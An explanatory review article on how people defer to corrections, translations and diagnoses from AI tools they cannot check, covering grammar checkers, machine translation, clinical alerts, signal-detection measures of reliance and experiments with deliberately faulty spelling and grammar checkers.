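# Deference to AI feedback by users who cannot verify its corrections

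## What it means to accept a correction one cannot check

Deference to AI feedback means accepting a correction, translation or diagnosis from an AI system without being able to judge whether it is right. Research on it draws on older studies of automation in cockpits and control rooms, and on newer work on writing assistants, translation software and medical decision aids. In all these settings, the people who most need help tend to be the least able to check it.

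A learner of English writes "The landlord insisted that the tenant pay in cash." A grammar checker underlines "pay" and suggests "pays". The learner remembers that a verb takes an -s after a singular noun, finds the suggestion plausible and accepts it. But the original was correct, because English can use the bare verb after "insisted that" to express a demand. The new sentence may instead mean that the landlord claimed the tenant was already in the habit of paying cash.

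*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes an English speaker who wants to send official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour during the pandemic. The English speaker knows no Spanish and has to decide whether a machine translation is safe to send. In a similar case in Virginia in January 2021, the state health department's website used Google Translate, which turned "the vaccine is not required" into "la vacuna no es necesaria" (the vaccine is not necessary). According to the American Translators Association, students at George Mason University first reported the phrase to a member of the state's vaccination advisory group. The department's director of communications defended the translation in a local television report, WAVY's *Translation on Virginia Department of Health's website*, saying that many Spanish speakers read it as intended, to mean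 that nobody would force the vaccine on them. People who read Spanish therefore disagreed about whether the translation was wrong, and someone who knew no Spanish could not have followed their disagreement.

In medicine, a patient may type symptoms into a chatbot and get back the name of a disease with a paragraph of reasons. The patient has no medical training with which to check the answer. A newly qualified doctor on a night shift may pick up an electrocardiogram on which the machine has printed its interpretation, "atrial fibrillation", an irregular heart rhythm. The doctor has some training and could in principle read the trace, but may hesitate to overrule the printout while a ward full of other patients is waiting.

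### Degrees of not being able to check

These people are not all stuck in the same way. The English speaker with the Spanish notice cannot read Spanish, so rereading it for an hour would not help. Robertson and Díaz (2022), in *Understanding and Being Understood*, point out that researchers studying trust in machine learning often assume the user is a domain expert who can fall back on personal judgement when an output looks doubtful. But people often turn to translation software because they do not know the language and have nobody to interpret for them, so they can neither check the translation nor get one another way.

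The language learner has partial skill. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by grouping people into those with no Spanish, some Spanish and high proficiency. Partial skill can give a learner reasons to accept bad advice. The rule about the -s is real, and the learner applied it sensibly, but it does not govern that sentence.

Other users have the skill to check a correction but lack the time. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) counts skilled professionals among those at risk, especially when they have too little time or support to examine an output that sounds plausible. It mentions the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six case citations made up by a language model. Any lawyer can look up a citation. It is harder to say whether a doctor on a night shift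 can check an output, because a check that would take twenty minutes is in practice unavailable to someone who has five.

It also matters whether events later expose the mistake. A wrong diagnosis may come to light when the patient fails to improve. The learner who clicked "pays" will probably never hear about the mistake, and the English speaker may never find out how the neighbour understood the notice. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), a paper on language models as language teachers, describes how a student's text can be accurate on the surface while the student's own competence has not improved, without either student or teacher noticing the gap. Ibrahim and colleagues also include advice on life choices, creative decisions and ethics, where there is no agreed answer for later events to reveal. Most evidence on writing, translation and medicine concerns simpler cases, where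 a competent expert could mark the advice right or wrong.

### How the tools produce their advice

*Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant et al., 2022) traces automated writing feedback from hand-written rules through statistical classifiers to systems borrowed from machine translation. A rule looks for a pattern, such as a singular noun next to a verb without an -s, and displays a stock message. A classifier estimates which preposition or article is most likely in a given slot. A translation-style corrector treats the learner's sentences as one language and corrected English as another, and translates the first into the second. Of the three, only the rule comes with a reason that a person wrote in advance.

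Commercial products mix the methods. The writing assistant Grammarly, for example, describes its system as a combination of rules, patterns and machine learning. It marks text with coloured underlines. The user can click an underline to read a short explanation, then accept or dismiss the suggestion.

Hyland (2026), in *AI Feedback to L2 Writers* (L2 means second language), notes that chatbots like ChatGPT can rewrite a sentence or an entire text, explain an error and answer follow-up questions. They can also give different feedback on the same text when a user asks twice. According to *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, they typically respond to a learner's mistake by immediately reformulating it, often without an explanation. A learner who receives a rewritten paragraph has to work out what has changed before judging any of it, whereas a tool that underlines errors presents one decision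 at a time.

Machine translation software learns from large collections of texts and their human translations. It builds its output piece by piece, and each piece is a likely continuation given the source text and the words already in place. General-purpose language models do the same job from a prompt. The user normally sees ordinary prose, with nothing to distinguish a near-guess from a phrase that appeared many times in the training data. There is usually no accept button, so people accept a translation by sending it or acting on it.

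Clinical decision support is software that advises clinicians about a particular patient, often through alerts. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated prescribing system built for medical students close to qualifying. As soon as the user entered a problematic prescription, an alert appeared with a general warning, followed by the details. The user could remove the medicine, or type a reason and prescribe it anyway, and could consult a standard drug reference.

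Other medical aids use a model trained on labelled scans or records to assign a new patient a category or risk score. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that such a model may return a confident prediction of low cancer risk even for a case unlike its training data. Users can therefore rely on a stated percentage only to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the share of cases that turn out right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the further concern that chatbots' fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than their output warrants, though none of the studies in the review tested this directly.

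### How the advice goes wrong

The underline beneath "pay" was a false flag, which means the software marked something correct as an error. A missed error is the opposite failure, a real mistake such as "She is married with a doctor" that gets no underline. Software can also find a real mistake and repair it badly. If a learner writes "I am living here since 2019", the checker might propose "I was living here since 2019", when the sentence needs "have been living". A wrong fix may be especially hard to resist, because a learner who already suspected a mistake sees that suspicion confirmed and accepts the repair too.

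Prescribing software can fail in the same ways. It can give an alert about a safe medicine, give no alert about a dangerous one, or correctly flag a wrong dose but recommend another wrong dose.

Papers use different names for these failures. A false flag is a false positive in some and a false negative in others, depending on whether the thing to detect is the error or the correct text. It is also not always clear what counts as an error. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes how language models alter grammatical text to make it more fluent. Some of these changes are harmless matters of taste, but others shift the meaning, as with the landlord. The usual score in this field, F0.5, gives more weight to precision (the share of proposed changes that are right) than to recall (the share of real errors that the system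 finds), so a system that over-corrects scores badly. That weighting partly suits users who cannot check, because a false flag can ruin a good sentence, while a missed error leaves a bad one as it was. But a missed error can also do harm if the writer takes the absence of an underline as approval and stops looking.

Translation needs different categories, because the software always produces output and any error is within it. Xiao and colleagues use a distinction that White and others drew in 1993 between fluency, which is how well formed the output is in its own language, and adequacy, which is how much of the original's meaning it carries. One of their fluency errors reads "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol", where the Spanish has "árbol" (tree). An English reader can see that something is wrong without knowing any Spanish. One of their adequacy errors turns "Vi una historia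 cobrar vida" (I saw a story come to life) into "I saw history come to life". "Historia" can mean either "story" or "history", and the English is flawless, so a reader can't detect the mistake without the Spanish.

Which errors a person can see therefore depends on the direction of the translation. Someone reading a foreign message translated into their own language may notice fluency errors but is unlikely to notice adequacy errors. Someone whose message is translated into a language they can't read knows exactly what the original meant but cannot see either kind of error in the result. The Virginia phrase, if one counts it as an error, was an adequacy error in grammatical Spanish on a website originally written in English.

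### Errors of commission and omission

A wrong suggestion does harm only through what the user does next. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on simulated flight tasks, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. False flags and wrong fixes can lead to commission errors, and missed errors can lead to omission errors.

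A user makes a commission error by following wrong advice, even if the advice is not to act. In the prescribing study by Lyell and colleagues, the commission error was to leave out a safe medicine because of a false alert, and the omission error was to let a dangerous prescription through because no alert appeared. *Black Box Warning*, on language models in infectious disease medicine, gives the example of a doctor who acts on a model's advice and starts HIV treatment too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal (fungal) infection. Sending a mistranslated notice is also a commission error.

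Omission errors are harder to attribute. A writer who leaves "married with" in an essay may have checked less carefully because the page showed no underlines, or may not know the right preposition. Alberdi and colleagues (2009), writing about alerting systems, object that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe such failures, because several mechanisms produce them and more training or new procedures will not address every one. Researchers can therefore learn little from a count of missed errors without a comparison group that worked without the tool.

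### Reliance, trust and automation bias

In this literature, reliance means following a recommendation. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Older work on automation calls the corresponding failures misuse and disuse. Ibrahim and colleagues extend over-reliance to include handing a task to a machine when one should not have, but this report uses the narrower meaning, which is easier to count. The term does not imply blame, since a learner who accepts the wrong correction "pays" has over-relied even if accepting it was sensible given what the learner knew.

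Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, take appropriate reliance to mean that people can tell right advice from wrong in each case and act accordingly, though researchers still disagree about the formula. A person who accepts everything from a very accurate system will do well most of the time but is still only complying. By this standard, the English speaker with the Spanish notice cannot rely appropriately without outside help.

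Automation bias is one explanation of over-reliance. Lyell and colleagues adopt a definition of it as the tendency to let an automated cue, such as an alert, replace actively looking for information and thinking it through. This definition assumes that the person had other information to look for. Pilots can check their gauges and prescribers can check a drug reference, so it is fair to ask why they did not. A monolingual sender has no comparable source to check. Automation bias therefore fits the junior doctor much better than the sender, and a remedy that makes people more vigilant may help the doctor a lot without helping a sender who cannot read Spanish.

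Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguish trust from reliance: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Beliefs about a machine influence that attitude, which shapes the person's intention to rely on the machine, but the person acts on the intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automated system and still not use it because switching it on takes too long or requires more effort than it saves.

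A person may also have little trust in a system but have to rely on it anyway, as Raees and Papangelis note. An English speaker who suspects that the Spanish is poor, but has no bilingual friend to ask and believes the neighbour needs the information tonight, may well send the message. The neighbour would then receive the same text as from someone who never doubted it, even though the sender would report low trust on a questionnaire.

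## How deference is modelled and measured

An English speaker who sends a doubtful translation because a neighbour needs it tonight may be making a sensible choice. That depends on how often the software is right, how much a correct translation would help and how much damage a wrong one would do.

### When it pays to accept advice unchecked

Suppose that a suggestion is right with probability p. Accepting it brings a benefit b if it is right and does harm h if it is wrong, while rejecting it leaves things as they were. On average, accepting is then worth pb − (1 − p)h, which is more than nothing when

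p > h / (b + h)

If a wrong suggestion does as much harm as a right one does good (h = b), the break-even point is 50%. A learner whose grammar checker is right nine times in ten would therefore benefit on average from accepting all its suggestions, even without understanding them. If the harm is twenty times the benefit, as it might be with a wrong drug dose, the break-even point rises to 20/21, or about 95%, so 90% accuracy is too low to justify accepting every suggestion.

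Doing nothing can also cause harm, since a neighbour who receives no notice may miss a vaccination. Counting that harm raises the benefit of sending a good translation and lowers the net harm of sending a bad one, so the sender can reasonably use a less accurate system. The formula covers only the suggestions the software makes, because the user has nothing to accept when the software misses an error.

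Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, defend deference with an extreme case. A person is right 60% of the time at some task, and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the AI, which turns out to be wrong. By the usual definition, which Fok and Weld call outcome-graded, this is over-reliance, yet it is hard to say what the person should have done differently. They prefer a strategy-graded definition, under which reliance is appropriate whenever one could expect the AI to do better than the person. They also imagine two loan applications with the same details and the same advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under outcome grading, following the advice was appropriate for the first borrower and inappropriate for the second, though nobody could have told the two apart.

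Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern a person might spot, from random errors, which don't. They write that if every error were random, people would perform best by always following an AI that does better than they do on average, and never following one that does worse. To someone who cannot read Spanish, every mistranslation is in effect random, even one a bilingual reader would notice at once. Experiments usually count following wrong advice as over-reliance even when the person could not tell it was wrong, so their rates of over-reliance do not show whether people chose badly.

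### Discrimination and acceptance bias

Two people can accept the same number of suggestions, one by judging each suggestion well and the other by clicking "accept" out of habit. Signal detection theory, which began as an account of how observers pick out a faint signal from noise, distinguishes these cases. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, explain how the theory applies to people working with automated aids. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to the advice itself, treating right advice as the signal and wrong advice as the noise.

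Imagine that each suggestion strikes the user as more or less plausible. Right suggestions seem more plausible on average, but the two groups overlap, because some wrong suggestions look excellent and some right ones look odd. The user accepts whatever falls above a personal cut-off. An observer who knows the correct answers can then work out two rates: H, the share of right suggestions that the user accepts, and F, the share of wrong suggestions that the user accepts. Discrimination is

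d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. If the plausibility of right and wrong suggestions follows two bell curves of the same width, d′ is the distance between their peaks. Bartlett and McCarley describe a d′ of 0 as chance performance and a d′ of 5 as nearly perfect.

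The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], is the position of the cut-off and measures acceptance bias. It is negative when the user leans towards accepting and positive when the user leans towards rejecting.

A user who cannot check suggestions at all accepts right and wrong ones at the same rate, so H equals F and d′ is zero. Advertising or a warning can still move the criterion, and so change how many wrong suggestions the user accepts, but d′ stays at zero unless the user learns something about which suggestions are wrong. For a user with partial skill, d′ could even be negative. If the checker's false flags tend to resemble rules from school, as "pays" did, the user may find them more convincing than its good suggestions.

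A change in acceptance bias, meaning how readily people accept advice whether it is right or wrong, can easily be mistaken for better judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice with and without explanations in ordinary language. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no sign that they raised adherence more for right advice than for wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

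### A worked example

In this example, 90 of 100 suggestions are right and 10 are wrong. User A cannot tell them apart and accepts 80% of each kind. User B has some skill at telling them apart and accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The last two columns give the net value in units of b, first if a wrong suggestion does as much harm as a right one does good, and then if it does twenty times as much harm.

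| | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Total accepted | Net value, h = b | Net value, h = 20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 72 | 8 | 80 | +64 | −88 |
| User B | 81 | 3 | 84 | +78 | +21 |
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 100 | +80 | −110 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

User A has a d′ of 0 and user B a d′ of about 1.8, but a company that measured only overall uptake would see little difference between them, at 80% and 84%. Of the suggestions A accepts, 90% are right, the same share as in the whole batch. Of those B accepts, 81 in 84 are right, or about 96%. This is just above the 95% break-even point that applies when errors are harmful, so in that case B comes out ahead and A does not.

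When errors do little harm, accepting everything scores 80, which beats even user B's 78, because B rejects nine right suggestions along with seven wrong ones. Accepting everything also wins, by 90 to 88, if appropriate reliance is scored as the number of right suggestions accepted plus the number of wrong ones rejected. This total can therefore rise just because people have become more willing to accept suggestions.

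Accepting four suggestions in five, as User A does, is never the best policy. With a d′ of zero, the user should accept everything if the tool is above the break-even point and nothing if it is below. Fok and Weld make a similar point with an AI that reports that a maze has a way through but does not show the path. A person who is not going to solve the maze can only trust the answer blindly or disregard it. In practice people often compromise. Bartlett and McCarley describe probability matching, in which people follow an aid about as often as it is right, and cite studies that found it among operators who could not see the raw data. Given 100 suggestions from a 90% reliable checker, someone who did this would accept 81 right and 9 wrong ones. If each wrong acceptance subtracts as much as a right one adds, the net value is 72, against 80 for accepting everything.

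User B has more room to adjust. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out, for people working with automated sensors, that the best criterion depends on how common signals are, how well the person can detect them, and the possible harms and benefits. B should accept a suggestion only if its level of plausibility is at least (1 − p)h / pb times as likely in a right suggestion as in a wrong one. With p at 90% and h at twenty times b, that threshold is about 2.2. If B adopted it with no gain in skill, B would accept about 61 of the right suggestions and on average 0.9 of the wrong ones, and the net value would rise from +21 to about +43. For user A, any level of plausibility is equally likely in right and wrong suggestions, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the rule reduces to the break-even formula.

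Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfake videos. When the AI contradicted them, people gave way 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages imply a d′ of only about 0.4 and a criterion of about +0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and tended to reject advice overall. In one dataset, people trying to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51% of the time unaided, while the AI was right 87% of the time. According to Berger and colleagues, these people would have done much better by taking more of its advice. But everyone in the ten datasets had formed their own opinion before the AI contradicted them, and their reluctance may not carry over to users who have none.

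### What the studies count

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, of which 13 reported over-reliance and 8 reported under-reliance. The main measures of reliance differ in their denominators and in whether people must give their own answer before they see the advice.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of | First judgement needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the AI | All decisions | No |
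| Agreement with wrong advice | Final decisions that match wrong advice | All cases of wrong advice | No |
| Switch fraction | Changes of mind to the AI's answer | Cases where the first judgement differed from the AI's | Yes |
| Right-to-wrong switches | Right first judgements that the person changed to wrong ones | All cases, or only some of them | Yes |
| Weight of advice | Distance moved towards the advice | Distance between first estimate and advice | Yes |
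| Confidence-weighted accuracy | Confidence, added if right and subtracted if wrong | All decisions | No |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first judgements that the person corrected by following right advice | Cases where a wrong first judgement met right advice | Yes |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first judgements that the person kept despite wrong advice | Cases where a right first judgement met wrong advice | Yes |

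The rate of agreement with wrong advice is the false-alarm rate (F) in signal detection theory. It is the most direct measure of over-reliance, but without the hit rate (H), the rate of agreement with correct advice, it cannot distinguish a credulous user from one who has good reason to accept everything. The agreement fraction mixes H and F, as in the 80% and 84% figures above.

Even measures with the same name can be calculated differently. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on people who overrate their own competence, calculates the switch fraction by dividing the number of switches by the number of initial disagreements. Raees and Papangelis describe it as a percentage of decisions. If someone initially disagrees with the AI in 30 of 100 decisions and switches in 12 of those, the switch fraction is 40% by the first definition and 12% by the second. Measures of switches from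 right to wrong also vary. Ki and colleagues, in their trial of aids for people sending translations, count these switches as a share of all cases. Schemmer and colleagues count them as a share of cases where the person was initially right and the AI's advice was wrong. If there were 15 such cases in 100 decisions and the person switched in six, the rate would be 6% by the first method and 40% by the second.

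Weight of advice suits numerical estimates. It measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) asked students what proportion of a news article a human had written, showed them an estimate from ChatGPT or another student, and let them revise. A student who started at 40%, saw advice of 80% and moved to 50% would have covered a quarter of the distance, for a weight of 0.25. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the distance is zero. It also doesn't account for the quality of the advice. Fu and Hanaki examined quality separately and found that students improved mainly when they relied on good advice.

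Ki and colleagues calculated confidence-weighted accuracy from participants' decisions and their confidence ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. A right decision scores the rating divided by 5, a wrong decision scores the negative of that amount, and the average falls between −1 and 1. Ki and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign of accurate decisions with well-calibrated confidence. But claiming more confidence can also raise the score. Someone who is right 70% of the time averages 0.24 by always claiming a confidence of 3, and 0.40 by always claiming 5. The score is therefore a doubtful measure of calibration, especially for people who have no basis for their confidence.

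Schemmer and colleagues designed relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance because a person who agrees with correct advice may have been persuaded by it or may have held that view already. They therefore exclude every case where the person's first judgement matches the advice. Among 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure to mean that participants could recognise wrong advice to a high degree.

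Signal detection theory suggests a less favourable reading. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who gave up a right first judgement must have switched to the AI's wrong one. This happened in about 28% of the cases where the first judgement was right and the AI was wrong (F). When the first judgement was wrong and the AI was right, participants switched in about 30% of cases (H). That gives a d′ of about 0.04, which means they barely distinguished right advice from wrong. They mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI advised. A second group, who saw the words that had influenced the AI, switched to right advice in about 39% of cases and to wrong advice in about 31%. Their d′ was about 0.2, so they distinguished the two somewhat better.

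Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure the damage in payoffs instead. They distinguish the loss caused by following the AI too often or too seldom from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. The idea applies loosely to user A when errors carry a heavy penalty. Perfect choices would be worth +90, and the best possible set of 80 acceptances would be worth +80. User A gets −88, so 10 units of the shortfall come from accepting too few suggestions and 168 come from accepting the wrong ones.

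### When the first judgement is a guess

Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that people can make their own prediction about each case before they consult the AI, an assumption many other researchers leave unstated. In 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, researchers asked participants for such a prediction first. That is a reasonable request of a doctor reading a scan, but Ki and colleagues had to make it of people who knew little or no Spanish. Before any help appeared, each participant saw an English sentence with its Spanish translation and was told to do their best to decide whether the translation was safe to send.

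Someone who cannot check a translation may judge it by their general opinion of translation software, or they may guess. If they guess between two options, about half of the wrong advice will happen to match their answer. Relative self-reliance excludes those cases, although the person ends up with the wrong answer in most of them. In the other half, the person has guessed correctly and then receives wrong advice. The measure counts them as over-relying if they give up the guess and as showing correct self-reliance if they keep it, though they had no knowledge to rely on either way. In these cases, it measures how readily people abandon a guess.

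The language learner's case is clearer, because the learner's own sentence can serve as a first judgement. The learner's "The tenant pay in cash" was right, so accepting the checker's "pays" is a full switch from right to wrong. Even so, the learner may have copied the phrase without knowing why it was right.

H and F do not require a first judgement, so they apply to all these users, although researchers still need a comparison group, as they do for missed errors. H and F also do not show what the person was thinking. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, point out that a person who follows wrong advice may have missed the error or may have noticed it and followed the advice anyway, and that measures of reliance do not distinguish between the two. They also question the ideal behind the measures, because someone who could always tell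 right advice from wrong might not need the AI, and AI is most useful where people do not know the answer.

### Learning how reliable a tool is

The break-even formula requires a value for p, which people would normally estimate from experience. Someone who carries an umbrella on a forecaster's advice finds out by evening whether it rained, but a learner who accepts "pays" doesn't find out whether the correction was right. After 500 such suggestions, a learner who never hears the outcome has had much the same experience whether the checker is right 99% or 70% of the time. That experience gives the learner no reason to favour one figure over the other, so their initial opinion of the checker stays the same.

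The feedback users do get can mislead them. A false flag may raise a learner's opinion of the checker if the correction matches a half-remembered rule, because the match feels like proof that the checker is reliable. A neighbour may laugh about a garbled sentence but will not mention a fluent one that is missing a "not", so the sender hears about fluency errors but never about adequacy errors, which change the meaning.

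When errors have serious consequences, a few checked cases are not enough to show that a tool is accurate enough to rely on. Suppose a teacher goes through 20 of the checker's suggestions and finds all of them right. A checker that is right only 90% of the time would still get 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time. To be reasonably sure that a tool's accuracy is above a break-even point of 95%, the user would need to check about 60 suggestions in a row without finding an error.

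Experiments often give participants feedback that real users lack. Schemmer and colleagues told people whether they had been right on two practice reviews, but not during the main task. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues reused, participants predicted whether offenders would be rearrested and learned the true outcome for the first 14. Guo and colleagues distinguish between people who misjudge the AI's accuracy and people who know it but still choose badly. The first problem may simply be a lack of information, which a developer could supply by publishing the results of tests on new cases.

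### Whether a good track record is enough

A published accuracy figure would supply p, but it would not show the user which outputs are wrong. If software translates 97% of public notices correctly and the break-even point is 95%, sending every notice is the right general policy, but the sender has no way to identify and hold back the 3% that are wrong. Fok and Weld note that if a person decides on past performance alone, the person and the AI together cannot do better than the AI by itself. The person may be right to defer but is not checking the software, even if an organisation requires human approval of each message for that purpose. The figure may not even apply to the notice in hand, if the developer tested the software on simpler or more familiar texts.

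A more detailed track record can help users see when a system is likely to be wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera with automatic exposure, which usually works but can go wrong in snowy landscapes. Experienced photographers know this, so they only have to notice snow to realise they should override it. Similarly, if tests showed that a translation system often mistranslated sentences with "not required" or "unless", an English speaker could look for those words in the English text and ask for help with them.

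The sender also knows from the English what is at stake in each message. Benefit and harm vary a great deal between a party invitation and instructions for a child's medicine. Software that is right 90% of the time may be good enough for the invitation but well below the break-even point for the medicine. The sender can sort messages this way without knowing Spanish, but will still need a bilingual reader for the most important ones.

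## Experiments with wrong advice from spelling and grammar checkers

Experimenters can test how people respond to wrong advice by giving them some on purpose. They prepare a text with known errors and a checker with known mistakes, which lets them count false flags and missed errors separately. Either some participants edit with the checker and others without it, or all of them use checkers that differ in reliability. If the experimenters assign these conditions at random, they can attribute a clear difference in the results to the checker. Records of real use rarely allow this, because nobody knows how the same writer would have done without the tool.

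### One letter and three kinds of error

Galletta and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2005. They asked 65 students at a university in the northeastern United States to edit a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003. The spelling and grammar checker was on for 37 of them and off for the other 28. The letter contained five errors that Word flagged, five correct passages that it flagged as errors and five errors that it missed, such as "Go ahead with the complete role-out". The researchers also split the students at the median verbal score on standardised admissions tests into 33 stronger and 32 weaker writers.

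The correct flags helped everyone, but they helped weaker writers most. Weaker writers left many more of these five errors in the letter than stronger writers did when neither group had the checker, but no more when both groups used it.

With the checker off, stronger and weaker writers did about equally well on the five correct passages. With it on, Word's false flags made both groups do far worse, and verbal scores made no detectable difference. Lack of skill is therefore not the whole explanation, because the students mostly saw nothing wrong with the passages when Word had not underlined them. But each combination of ability and checker setting contained only about 16 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage for stronger writers.

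Galletta and colleagues also describe how one false flag can lead to another. Word underlines "regression" in the correct sentence "Multiple regression was run" and suggests "regressions". If the writer accepts, Word underlines "was" and suggests "were". The result, "Multiple regressions were run", is grammatical but has a different meaning, since multiple regression is a single statistical method. The second flag is correct once the first change has been made, so a writer who checks only the grammar will find nothing wrong.

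With the checker on, the stronger writers lost their advantage in catching the errors it missed. They had left the fewest of these errors with it off, but left nearly twice as many with it on, about as many as the weaker writers. The letter contained only five such errors, so the difference can't have been more than about two and a half errors per person.

Galletta and colleagues thought that the stronger writers had relied on the checker and stopped looking for errors. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) discusses another explanation, which Alberdi and colleagues proposed later. A strong writer may notice "role-out", hesitate, and then decide it is correct because it is not underlined. A weak writer would not have noticed it anyway, so the missing underline does no further harm. If this is right,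 the problem should arise mainly with difficult errors. Gadala and colleagues cite a study of breast X-rays with that pattern, in which computer prompts made only the more able readers worse at finding difficult signs of cancer. The two explanations suggest different remedies, since telling people to keep reading will not help someone who has already noticed the word but relied on the software to decide whether it was correct.

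The letter does not show whether a checker helps or harms overall, because Galletta and colleagues put equal numbers of each kind of error in it. The software is also old. In a test they cite, Word 2003 found only six of the 20 most common grammar errors and suggested a wrong correction for two of them. A current checker may make fewer mistakes, but the experiment is still useful evidence of what people do when a checker is wrong.

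### Fewer missed errors or fewer false flags

A developer can usually reduce missed errors only by accepting more false flags. The alert threshold, which is how likely an error must be before the software flags it, controls this trade-off. Gadala and colleagues tested whether the best threshold depends on the user. They chose their sample size to detect an effect as large as the one Galletta and colleagues had found, and recruited 47 people, mostly students. About half were native English speakers.

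Each person edited four passages of about 650 words with a simulated spell-checker that highlighted words in red but suggested no corrections. Each person was warned that the checker sometimes highlighted correct words and missed mistakes. They edited one easy and one difficult passage with a sensitive setting, which flagged every misspelling along with many correct words. They edited the other two with a more specific setting, which flagged fewer correct words but missed some misspellings. The checker made the same total number of mistakes under both settings.

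| Passage | Setting | Misspellings in the passage | Missed errors | False flags | Errors left after editing (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Sensitive | 13 | 0 | 9 | 6.8 |
| Easy | Specific | 13 | 6 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Difficult | Sensitive | 17 | 0 | 12 | 11.6 |
| Difficult | Specific | 17 | 7 | 5 | 12.0 |

On average, the setting made little difference. But on the easy passages, the better editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors did better with the specific one. On the difficult passages, the weaker editors did somewhat better with the sensitive setting, and the better editors did about equally well with both. People who cannot check suggestions may therefore not always be better off with a cautious tool. It raises fewer false flags, but in a difficult text it may also miss errors they would not find themselves.

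The evidence for these differences is mixed. Gadala and colleagues tested eight versions of the claim that the better setting depends on ability, and only one reached statistical significance. In that version, they measured ability by the number of errors people left in the same four passages, so the measure overlapped with the outcome. The claim that the better setting depends on both ability and difficulty had more support, with three of four tests significant and the fourth just short of significance.

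A separate dictation test measured spelling ability. Good spellers left about 23 of the 60 misspellings across the four passages uncorrected, and poor spellers left about 36. But both groups turned about the same number of correct words into misspellings, 7.3 and 7.6 on average. Better spelling therefore gave little protection against this kind of mistake, much as verbal ability had given none against false flags in the business letter. The checker had wrongly flagged 29 words, so even if false flags caused all the new misspellings, people misspelled only about a quarter of those words. This figure leaves out harmless changes, such as "preventive" to "preventative", so it does not fully measure how often false flags influenced people.

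Participants also left about half of the misspellings uncorrected, although the checker had highlighted 47 of the 60. They had only six minutes for an easy passage and nine for a difficult one, and the checker marked words in red without suggesting corrections, which poor spellers may have needed. A tool that suggests corrections gives them that help, but it also makes a false flag much easier to accept.

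At the end, 35 people said which setting they preferred. They chose the setting that had given them better results no more often than would be expected by chance. Good spellers were no better at choosing, nor were people whose results had differed greatly between settings. Letting users adjust the threshold would therefore not be enough to match the tool to the user.

### How reliability and trust affect acceptance

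Zijlstra's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Automated Assistance and Perceptions of Trust and Confidence*, reduces editing to single judgements. In five experiments, participants either chose the better of two similar sentences or decided whether one sentence was correct. For each judgement, an imperfect writing aid gave advice and estimated how likely that advice was to be right. With this design, researchers can measure acceptance bias separately from skill.

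Zijlstra and Payne published an article based on this work in 2025. The aid in their experiment was fictional, so they could set its reliability. Groups with aids of different reliability differed in acceptance bias, and the thesis reports that those with a more reliable aid were more willing to accept its advice. Accepting more advice from a better aid is sensible, but greater willingness alone also leads people to follow more of its remaining mistakes.

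More surprisingly, participants could tell how good the aid was without being told whether its answers were right. Unlike users with no relevant skill, they could compare its advice with their own judgement on the sentences they felt sure about, and the aid's stated estimates may also have helped. This is consistent with the spell-checker's users failing to choose the setting that was better for them. Its two settings produced the same number of mistakes, so users would have had to work out which kind harmed them more.

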